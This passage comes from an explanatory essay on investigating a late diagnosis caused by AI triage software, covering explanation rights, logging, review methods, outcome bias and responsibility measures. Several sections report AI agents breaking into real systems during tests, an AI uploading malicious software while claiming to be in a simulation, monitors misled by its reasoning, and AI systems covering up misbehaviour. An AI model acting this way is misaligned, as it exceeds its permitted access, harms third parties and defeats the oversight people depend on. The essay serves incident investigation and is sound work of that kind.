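A hospital with only the first row could tell the patient only that a computer had rated the referral as low priority. Contracts can fill in some of the other rows, and the amended Article 25 may also help a little. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that when one provider modifies or integrates another's high-risk system, the original provider must supply documentation, known limitations and technical access for testing. But this duty applies between providers,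 so it doesn't give a hospital the right to obtain the logs of one patient's run.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that an explanation must enable people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. It calls for guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request. One of its examples is an AI calculation error that causes a medical examination to happen too late.

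That is almost exactly what happened to the patient in the hospital case, but Article 86 may not help them. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but does not appear to include sorting ordinary referrals. The scoring model is probably high-risk as a medical device under Annex I rather than Annex III. A patient in an emergency department could therefore have a right to an explanation that a patient on a waiting list lacks, even if the same company built both systems.

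### Access under data protection law

Under the GDPR, people can request a copy of their personal data without saying why they want it. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. In the hospital case, the patient could request the letter, the summary and the score, and should normally get an answer within a month, but the copy won't necessarily show how the hospital used the data.

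The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain data had received "equal weighting" and cited trade secrecy to withhold the rest. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

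The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are involved.

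To meet the "actually applied" standard, the hospital would need records of the scoring model's version, input and threshold from that afternoon. A brochure about how the model normally works would not be enough. To say how the result might have differed, the hospital would also need a score for a complete summary, which only the vendor can produce.

The hospital would argue that the stronger right doesn't apply to this patient, because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, and here a nurse accepted the label and a consultant signed the batch. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The patient would have a good argument that the decision was automated if nurses had accepted the label for 998 of the last 1,000 referrals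 without opening the letters, but a weaker one if they had often opened letters and changed grades.

So the record of what the nurse did helps determine which rights the patient has. The patient could have neither right if there was too much human involvement for the GDPR right to apply and Article 86 doesn't cover that kind of high-risk system.

### Limits on what an organisation may record

The GDPR also limits what records organisations may keep. They may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the Omnibus, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes them as still under negotiation.

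The chance that a patient's letter might be useful in an investigation is a weak reason to keep it in six different logs. The hospital would do better to keep one unaltered copy in the medical record, where it has to keep the letter for years anyway, and link to it from each run record. Version histories and instructions contain little personal data, so the hospital can keep them for as long as it uses the system and for some years afterwards. When someone reports a possible incident, the hospital can suspend deletion of the relevant records, because the GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims.

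A log of how many seconds a nurse spent on each letter is also personal data about the nurse, and a manager could use a year of it to rank staff. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, an employer with a works council, an elected body of employees, needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour.

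The sensible course for the hospital is to tell nurses what the software times and why, and to restrict who can see individual figures. It might keep those figures for a year, long enough for most late diagnoses to emerge, and only team totals after that. The one-year period is a judgement rather than a legal rule. A hospital whose patients typically wait nine months for an appointment would need to keep individual figures longer.

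Staff privacy also affects what patients can learn. In a 2023 case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that a customer could find out when and why staff had consulted his data. He was not entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions unless he needed them to exercise his rights. The patient might therefore learn that nobody opened the letter, but not which nurse was on duty.

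### Candour and liability

Records that a hospital keeps for safety or compliance can become evidence against it. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act, and A&O Shearman advises companies to make their compliance documents robust enough for these claims as well as for regulators. This is sound legal advice, but a risk assessment written in anticipation of a lawsuit is likely to be less frank about the risks.

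Courts in common-law countries can ordinarily order a party to disclose relevant internal documents, including damaging ones, unless legal privilege protects them. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow sought the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The railway had prepared the report both to prevent further accidents and to inform its lawyers. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, ordered disclosure because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. This rule gives organisations a perverse incentive, because a hospital is more likely to have to disclose a review it conducts mainly to protect patients than one it conducts mainly to defend itself.

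Aviation has special rules to avoid this. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for accident investigations, authorities may release witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation only if they decide that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to this and future investigations. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in damages claims, but the bar does not cover factual reports by NTSB investigators. A 2014 EU regulation protects both reports of aviation incidents and the people who make them. Employers may not punish staff over what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk.

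Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can voluntarily send reports and analyses of errors to a patient safety organisation, a listed body that studies them. This "patient safety work product" is confidential, and litigants generally can't obtain it. Courts can order disclosure in some criminal cases, but only after a judge examines the material in private. The Act also forbids hospitals to punish staff for reporting in good faith.

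| | What receives protection | What an injured person can still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Witness statements, cockpit recordings and, in US damages claims, official conclusions on cause | Factual reports |
| US patient safety law | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | Medical records and other original records |
| Ordinary litigation | Legal advice and documents mainly for litigation | Most other relevant documents |

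The US healthcare protection does not cover medical records, or information that a hospital collects separately from its safety reporting system. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that it also did not cover reports of adverse incidents that state law required hospitals to make or keep. If the United States adopted a logging duty like the one in Article 12, a hospital probably could not make those logs secret by sending copies to a patient safety organisation.

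### Should AI incident records have similar protection?

The main argument for protection is that, without it, companies as well as nurses may keep records defensively. A vendor that fears claims from every customer may not tell one hospital what went wrong at another. But if ten hospitals use the same summariser and each notices two missing symptoms a year, they may have to combine their reports to discover the pattern.

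Aviation's experience supports this argument, but less firmly than its admirers suggest. Aviation workers have sent well over a million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The system removes names from the reports and offers many of the workers who file them relief from penalties for unintentional violations. We can't tell from the number of reports how much confidentiality alone encourages reporting, or whether secrecy in court would have the same effect on a software company.

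Injured people have a strong case for access to the records, because the hospital and its suppliers hold nearly all the evidence that a patient would need for a negligence claim. If the hospital could label the whole file "safety material", it could hide a fault it had known about for a year. Learning from the incident confidentially might still help future patients, but the injured patient would lose a claim they could have proved with the records.

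A new EU product liability directive counts software as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A vendor that could have produced the log but didn't may therefore be worse off than one that discloses a damaging log. The directive covers manufacturers, so it would help more with a claim against the vendor than with one against the hospital for how it used the product.

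The argument that disclosure discourages candour applies much better to people than to machines. A scoring model's output does not change because a court may read it. The hospital or vendor might choose to log less, but a legal duty to keep logs would address that better than secrecy. Run records, version histories, thresholds and approvals should therefore be available to the injured person, with other patients' data removed. It is easier to justify protecting what staff tell a safety review afterwards, and the reviewers' analysis, from disclosure, as long as the facts remain available from another source.

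The nurse's note, "Summary looks thin, no time to open the letter", is harder to classify. The nurse wrote it while dealing with the referral, so under the US Act it would probably count as an original record and receive no protection. The patient also has a good claim to see it, since it may be the only evidence that the hospital gave nurses too little time. Instead of keeping such notes confidential, lawmakers could protect nurses from punishment for writing them honestly, with exceptions like those in the EU's aviation rules. The hospital might still have to pay compensation because of the note, and managers might pressure nurses to stop writing them, so the protection would have to cover that pressure too.

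## Conducting the review after an incident

A hospital that learns of a late diagnosis should start saving records the same day, before it decides what kind of review to hold. A review team would normally work in this order, going back a step when new evidence requires it:

1. Preserve the logs. Suspend automatic deletion inside the hospital, and ask the vendor and the summariser's supplier in writing to do the same.
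2. Freeze the models and their configuration. Save the versions, instructions, settings and threshold from the day of the triage, and the current ones if they differ.
3. Fix the scope. Write down the questions, the period under review and who may change either.
4. Build a timeline from the records before interviewing anyone.
5. Interview the people involved, including the patient and the family doctor.
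6. Mark the gaps. For each one, note whether the event never happened, nobody recorded it, or the record is lost, and write "unknown" if the team can't tell.
7. Analyse the causes.
8. Ask the people in the account to check the draft.

Other patients may be waiting because of the same fault, so the hospital can't wait until step 8 to help them. Once it has saved a copy of the faulty configuration and notified the regulator if the law requires it, the hospital can correct the live system and recheck recent referrals.

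### Saving the evidence and setting the scope

Organisations often discover an incident late. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after its agents first misbehaved to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. A hospital may take months, so its first request to suppliers should cover every record connected with the referral, even those that seem irrelevant. Staff should hash the originals, work only from copies, and note who made each copy and when.

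A review that covers too short a period can miss decisions that contributed to the incident. Redwood Research reports that almost all the data in the outside investigation at OpenAI came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI later described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July, both of which were outside the investigation's scope. If the hospital reviewed only the afternoon of the triage, it would similarly miss the threshold vote and the 14 weeks of waiting. Its review should cover the period from the purchase of the two models to the diagnosis, and the lead reviewer should be able to extend the scope by giving a written reason.

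Reviewers may also find that their search was too narrow. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had found the incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

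### Reconstructing what each person could see

Each row of the timeline should contain one event, its time and the record that supports it. Recollections go in a separate column, so readers can tell a log entry from a memory. Each gap gets its own row, such as "server log missing from 13:50 to 14:20".

To find out what the nurse could see, the team can load the referral into a test copy of the triage software, using that day's version and removing everything that staff added later. They should note what was visible without scrolling and what took a click or another login. They also need the rota, the length of the queue and any interruptions, because a letter one click away is less accessible to someone with forty seconds per referral. The same exercise for the other decision-makers might produce this:

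| Information | Triage nurse | Consultant | Threshold committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and score | On screen | One click away | Not provided |
| Symptom in the letter | One click away | Two clicks away | Not provided |
| Summaries sometimes omit symptoms | Known to a few colleagues | Not known | Not known |
| Referrals waiting for a grade | Number on screen | Number on screen | Monthly average |

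The third row would deserve a closer look. If a few nurses knew about the omissions, reviewers should find out whether they had anyone to tell. When reviewers write that information was "available", they should also say where, since that word alone could describe every cell in the nurse's column.

### Interviewing people and questioning models

The critical decision method is an interview technique that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer takes the person through one incident several times. First the person tells the story without interruption. Then the two arrange the events on a timeline and mark the points where the person made a decision, or could have made a different one. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they were trying to achieve, which options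 they considered, and whether the situation reminded them of an earlier case. Finally, the interviewer asks what-if questions, such as "Would a longer summary have changed your decision?"

The interviewer should ask the nurse to describe what happened without the logs, then show the nurse the logs and ask for a second account. The logs can then help correct the first account without having shaped it from the start. The interviewer should also prefer questions that assume little, such as "What were you looking at?", over ones like "Why didn't you open the letter?", which implies that opening it was the obvious thing to do.

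The method is weaker in this case because it relies on memory. A commander remembers a dangerous fire, but the nurse may have graded 200 referrals that day, and nothing made this one stand out. If the nurse says "I don't remember", the interviewer should write that down and move on, because pressing is likely to produce a plausible guess. The nurse can still describe an ordinary shift or grade a few similar referrals while thinking aloud.

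Investigators can also question an AI model, and they have good reason to ask why it acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly caused harm, and that researchers who have examined alarming behaviour closely have mostly found benign explanations. But a model's answers are poor evidence. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later cut the transcript off at various points and inserted questions about real-world harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note.

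A better test is to return the model to the same moment and change one thing, which reviewers can't do with a person. Shortly before the model committed to the upload, Anthropic inserted evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of runs with or without this evidence. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore explains less of its behaviour than it seemed to. The belief was still relevant, because one unambiguous line saying that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every run. Anthropic's first report relied on the model's statements about what it believed, and the company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

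### Reading large logs with AI

People should read the whole file on a single referral themselves, since it is only a few dozen pages. AI is useful when the hospital wants to know whether the summariser left out symptoms when it summarised 60,000 earlier letters. AI suits a task if there is too much material for people to read in time and a person can check each finding against the original.

Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read some logs by hand before automating anything, to learn what to search for. They suggest sampling long and short transcripts, cases just above or below a threshold, runs with tool errors, and suspiciously fast successes. In their own example, they looked for AI agents that had refused to do parts of a cybersecurity test by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. For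 analysis with a language model, they recommend including an "other" category to capture patterns nobody expected.

The hospital then needs to measure what the AI reader misses. Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents, but this is only slightly reassuring, because the people who built the search knew what those incidents looked like. Also, if the four were typical, a search that catches 47 per cent of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty.

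A hospital could do better by deleting a symptom from each of 50 correct summaries and mixing these in with the rest. If the AI reader found all 50 omissions, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that the reader detects at least about 94 per cent of omissions of that kind. Staff should also read a random sample of the summaries that the AI reader passed as complete, because real omissions may be subtler than planted ones.

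AI readers can also be misled by the text they review. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. One remedy is to give a second reader only the actions and the results. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent of results as real. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies were asked directly, while in many cases the original model had not raised the subject. But it suggests that a reader without the surrounding context may notice more.

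METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that monitor them as critical to security. Any AI used to read the logs should therefore not have permission to change them. Where possible, the hospital should use a different model for this task from the one under review.

### One root cause or several failed controls

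Many reviews look for a root cause by asking "why?" about each answer in turn, but the cause they find depends on which true answer the reviewers pick at each step and when they stop asking. In the hospital, the diagnosis was late because the appointment was late, and the appointment was late because the label was "routine". If reviewers explain the label by the low score, and the score by a symptom missing from the summary, the root cause would be the summariser. They could instead say that the label was "routine" because the nurse accepted it, and that the nurse accepted it because the nurse had not opened the letter, which would make the root cause the nurse, or the rota.

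A single chain also cannot show two causes side by side, such as the missing symptom and the raised threshold. *Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination* (Purohit, Feuerle and Hecker, 2026) summarises the theory behind this objection, which is that failures in tightly coupled systems emerge from interactions and that single-cause explanations misdescribe them.

Anthropic's incidents show how reviewers can stop too early once they have found a true cause. Its July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and Anthropic still believes they would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. When it looked further, it found that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real. It also found that its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise with such mixed signals and no solution within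 the exercise's scope. It searched the models' training for a single root cause of their biased reasoning and did not find one.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). She treats an accident as a failure of control. Every safe system has people, rules and devices meant to keep it within limits. Each of these controllers acts on a model of the situation that depends on the feedback it receives. The reviewer asks why each control failed to prevent the loss.

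Reviewers first describe the loss and the limit that should have prevented it. They then draw the control structure, meaning who directs whom and what feedback comes back. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense given its information and circumstances. Finally, they look for faults in the structure as a whole, such as two controllers with overlapping duties or a change that nobody reassessed, and then make recommendations.

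### CAST in the hospital

The loss is the late diagnosis, and the limit is that a patient with a worrying symptom must not wait in the routine queue. Suppose the records and interviews supported these findings:

| Controller | What it should control | Why this did not prevent the delay | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurse | Wrong labels | Had forty seconds per referral and a summary that looked complete enough to use | Which "routine" patients later proved urgent |
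| Consultant | Wrong grades that the nurse missed | Signed 40 referrals at once, believing that the nurse had read the letters | How many letters the nurse had opened |
| Threshold committee | The cut-off between urgent and routine | Believed that the scores came from whole letters, and looked mainly at clinic capacity | How many urgent patients fell below 0.30 |
| Vendor | The conditions in which its model works | Had tested the model on whole letters and did not know that the hospital sent summaries | Samples of what the hospital sent |
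| Regulator | The safety of the scoring model | Assessed it as a separate product, while the summariser was general office software outside its remit | Reports of harm from the two together |

The team would see from the table that the nurse and the consultant each relied on the other. The nurse accepted doubtful labels partly because a senior doctor would sign them, and the consultant signed because a nurse had checked them. The two checks look independent on an organisation chart, but together they provided less scrutiny than a single check would have. Interviewing only one of them would probably not reveal this.

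All five also lacked much the same feedback. Specialists in the clinics knew whenever a "routine" patient turned out to be urgent, but that information went only into the patient's notes. If the hospital had bought the scoring model first and added the summariser a year later, someone should have tested the two together. The team would ask whether anyone had the job of noticing that this test was needed, and if so, who.

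CAST takes longer than asking "why?" five times, and two teams may draw different control structures for the same hospital. The team also needs answers from the vendor and the regulator, who may not want to give them. Much of the published support for CAST comes from case studies in which analysts found more contributing factors than the official report had, which does not show that CAST prevents more accidents. For a simple fault, such as a scanner that drops every second page, asking "why?" five times is good enough. For a pipeline with several organisations and two AI models, the case for CAST is strong, because it leads analysts to examine the committee and the vendor even when only the nurse appears in the log.

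### What "blameless" means

Software companies such as Google and Etsy popularised the blameless postmortem, a written review of an outage or other failure. The writers assume that people acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for what made the mistake easy to make. The engineers involved usually help write it. Companies decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data, so nobody has to accuse a colleague to start one. Each follow-up task gets a named owner.

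Like teams that review web service outages, hospitals can decide in advance what triggers a review and hold it soon after the event. The analogy is weaker when someone has been hurt, because a web outage seldom leaves an injured person waiting for an explanation.

NHS England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, replaced a framework built around incidents classed as "serious", which typically led to a full investigation. Organisations now plan their responses around what they could learn. Some events still require an investigation, but for others organisations can choose between a full investigation and a short team discussion. The framework also asks them to involve patients, families and staff with compassion, and to analyse the system around a person's actions. It applies in England, but a hospital elsewhere could use the same approach.

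Involving the patient improves the evidence too. If the patient rang twice during the 14 weeks and the switchboard kept no record, only the patient can report those calls. The patient should also be one of the people who check the draft. Each of them can mark factual errors and add a comment, but none of them can veto it. If the nurse and the consultant disagree about what the signature meant, the report should give both versions.

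A well-run blameless review still holds people accountable for the most part, despite critics' objection that nobody answers for anything. The nurse still has to explain what happened, the committee has to give its reasons for the threshold, and a named manager has to carry out each change. Under the NHS framework, employers, professional regulators and courts decide liability and discipline in proceedings separate from reviews for learning, so a nurse who had falsified a record could still face an inquiry.

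The objection is stronger when reviewers use "the system" to avoid identifying decisions. A report that finds "insufficient governance of the threshold" protects the committee chair far more than the nurse, whose login is on the timeline. Thompson's criticism of the September 11 report, that reformers have to know who decided what, applies here. The hospital's report could omit people's names, but it should state that the committee raised the threshold, when it did so, and on what evidence. Reviewers should describe senior people's decisions in as much detail as the nurse's.

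### How the outcome affects the reviewers

Even reviewers who mean to be fair may judge the nurse more harshly because the patient came to harm. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) tested for this outcome bias with 212 people recruited on Twitter/X: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each participant read about three incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, along with the findings of an investigation. One patient suffered little or no harm, one severe harm and one died. The researchers varied which incident had which outcome and left everything else the same.

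| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the staff, from 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable the incident was, from 1 to 5 | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating, from 1 to 5 | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Public who chose a punitive recommendation | 25.0% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
| Healthcare staff who did | 12.7% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Experts who did | 14.6% | 12.2% | 24.4% |

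The shift in responsibility is statistically clear but small, at about a quarter of a point between no or low harm and death. Lea and colleagues argue that small shifts can add up, because the outcome affects whether people investigate, how they view the staff and what they recommend. The importance ratings are also a problem for the NHS framework. The hospital could learn just as much from a referral with the same missing symptom that was caught because the family doctor happened to ring, but people would feel less need to investigate it.

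Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it, but their figures are better evidence that the bias remains than that expertise reduces it. Experts held staff less responsible overall, with average ratings of 2.82 for those with a clinical background and 2.66 for the others, compared with 3.67 among the public. This doesn't show that the outcome influenced experts less, and the number of experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 6 to 10 out of 41 when the patient died. The gap between the public and the non-clinical experts, 1.01 points, was about four times as large as the effect of the outcome. The choice of panel members may therefore matter more than whether they know how the case ended.

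The study used short invented scenarios and individual judgements, so it doesn't show how a team would behave over several weeks. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) came a little closer in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, where groups of doctors discussed a psychiatric case and learned the outcome halfway through. The preliminary results cover only ten participants. Learning the outcome did not change which plan the doctors favoured, but groups told of a homicide put more stress than before on parts of a letter about risk to others. Doctors told that nothing bad had happened viewed the original plan more favourably.

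One safeguard is to hide the outcome from some reviewers. They would receive what the nurse saw on screen and a description of the working conditions, mixed with nine similar referrals that ended well, and write down their judgement of each before learning what happened. Ten other nurses could also grade the same set. If nine of them accept "routine" without opening the letter, the nurse in this case did what most colleagues would have done. People take more care than usual in a test, so the proportion in everyday work might be higher.

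Neither safeguard has good evidence behind it in incident reviews. Lea and colleagues list hiding the outcome among the methods that researchers still need to test, along with training investigators and having their work independently checked. Hiding the outcome is also hard in a hospital where everyone has heard about the case, and a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't examine what happened during the 14 weeks. Still, two outsiders can judge the triage decision blind with little extra work, while the main team does everything else. If their written verdict is much milder than the main team's, the main team should have to explain the difference.

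### Independence and access

Hiding an incident's outcome from reviewers doesn't remove their stake in what the review finds. A hospital reviewing itself may prefer to blame the vendor, and the vendor may prefer to blame the hospital. This conflict of interest is stronger at AI companies, which hold nearly all the evidence about their own models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of cases that outsiders pieced together from traces on the public internet, shows how little they can learn without access to that evidence. One entry from October 2026 describes an AI agent apparently searching archives of historical newspapers, and lists both the model and its operator as unknown.

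METR called in July 2026 for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and whether they deceived anyone, and then whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. For this they would need to:

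- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- see complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

For deeper investigations, METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early investigations could publish the basic facts sooner. This is sensible as long as the early report separates facts from explanations. Anthropic published its July report quickly, and the break-ins it described were real, but its explanation did not hold up.

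Companies have reasons to resist outside review. Transcripts can reveal trade secrets, customers' data or security holes that are still open, and a published finding may help someone sue. OpenAI's terms for its outside investigators, which included its right to redact non-public information, suggest that confidentiality was a major concern there. Outsiders can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks are good reasons to use secure rooms, vet staff and delay publication of some details, but much weaker reasons to let the company choose the questions.

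Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI did. Its agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would also have employee-level access for safety reviews. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement because problems like the Hugging Face attack arise long before a model is finished, too early for a last-minute outside test to catch them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator.

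Access of this kind may make a reviewer less independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

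The criticism of METR's authority is more serious, because more staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not fix it. Embedded researchers can find things that no outsider would know to ask about, but a company that dislikes their findings can end the arrangement. The NTSB's powers come from statute, so it does not depend on an airline's goodwill. Until AI investigators have similar powers, they will depend on agreements, and the best time to negotiate one is before an incident. The hospital's next contract could include a clause letting a reviewer from outside both organisations run the exact version of the scoring model on the original letter.

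## Assigning responsibility from the reconstructed chain

A complete timeline would show the hospital who did what, when, and with what information, but not who was responsible for the late diagnosis. Responsibility also depends on what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which reviewers can often test, and on what each person ought to have done, which no log records.

### What would have changed the outcome

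Reviewers use the but-for test to determine whether the referral would still have been routine without a particular act. Suppose they have the right version of the scoring model and have confirmed that it still scores the original summary at 0.22. They then replay the referral with the full letter in place of the summary, and the score rises to 0.27.

| What the reviewers change | Score | Threshold | Label |
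|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.30 | Routine |
| Full letter | 0.27 | 0.30 | Routine |
| Old threshold | 0.22 | 0.25 | Routine |
| Full letter and old threshold | 0.27 | 0.25 | Urgent |

Neither the missing symptom nor the raised threshold passes the test, although together they kept the patient in the wrong queue.

If we also assume that an upgrade by either the nurse or the consultant would have stood, each of them passes the but-for test, because one click by either would have been enough.

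In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a measure that covers both situations. They treat an act as a cause if the outcome would depend on it once certain other things had been different. Its degree of responsibility is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An act that is a cause of the outcome gets a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause gets 0. In the paper's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. One voter could change the result only after five others had switched sides, so each voter gets 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters gets 1.

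| Factor in the hospital case | Other changes needed first | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing symptom | Restore the old threshold | 1 | 1/2 |
| Raised threshold | Score the full letter | 1 | 1/2 |
| Nurse did not upgrade | None | 0 | 1 |
| Consultant did not upgrade | None | 0 | 1 |

These degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares and should not be used to divide a compensation bill. They are also sensitive to small differences in the replay. If the full letter had scored 0.31, the missing symptom would get a degree of 1 and the threshold 0. If it had scored 0.24, both would get 0, because the referral would have been routine even at the old threshold.

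In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) stresses that such results hold only within a chosen model of events. A model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused a cancer. Similarly, the hospital's model has no variable for the rota, so it can't assign a degree of responsibility to the managers who wrote the rota.

The numbers also depend on the model's level of detail. Suppose the summary would have included the symptom only if the hospital had written better instructions and the supplier had fixed a fault in its software. The instructions, the fault and the threshold would then each need two other changes, so each would get 1/3. The committee's number would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 although it had done nothing different. Halpern regards this dependence on a model as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model fits the facts.

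Some other measures do produce shares. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) defines the blameworthiness of a group and then divides it among individuals. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Applying it here means making the four corrections one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and counting how often each correction turns the referral urgent. The nurse's upgrade does so in 10 orders, the consultant's in 10, and the full letter and the old threshold in 2 each. Dividing these counts by 24 gives shares that add up to 1, but the nurse and the consultant together receive five-sixths.

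### Why these numbers do not measure fault

The nurse gets the highest possible degree of responsibility because the nurse could have changed the result alone. But the nurse had only forty seconds for the referral and saw only a summary that did not mention the symptom. The committee gets half as much, although its members had time to think and their decision affected every later patient.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of their definitions, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a harm may depend on what someone did without that person being blameworthy, for example because they were not aware of what they were doing.

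Courts may not follow these degrees either. Suppose two people throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Each thrower has a degree of 1/2, but if one has no money, American courts may let the owner recover the full $100 from the other.

Chockler and Halpern add a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

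Suppose one in 200 referrals labelled "routine" is actually urgent. If a nurse knows only this, their degree of blame for accepting the label is 1/200. If the rate is one in 50 when the summary looks thin, and the nurse should have known that, their degree of blame is 1/50. Both numbers are small because most of these patients are routine. But a nurse who accepts 200 thin summaries should expect to delay about four urgent patients, and a committee that sets a threshold for thousands of referrals should expect to delay many more. This is a good reason to demand more care from the committee in each decision.

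The calculation should use what the nurse knew, or should have known, at the time. Chockler and Halpern point out that a doctor whose patient has died will think it more likely than before that the treatment was dangerous. If reviewers used what the nurse believed after the diagnosis, they would build outcome bias into the calculation.

### Knowledge, control, duty and alternatives

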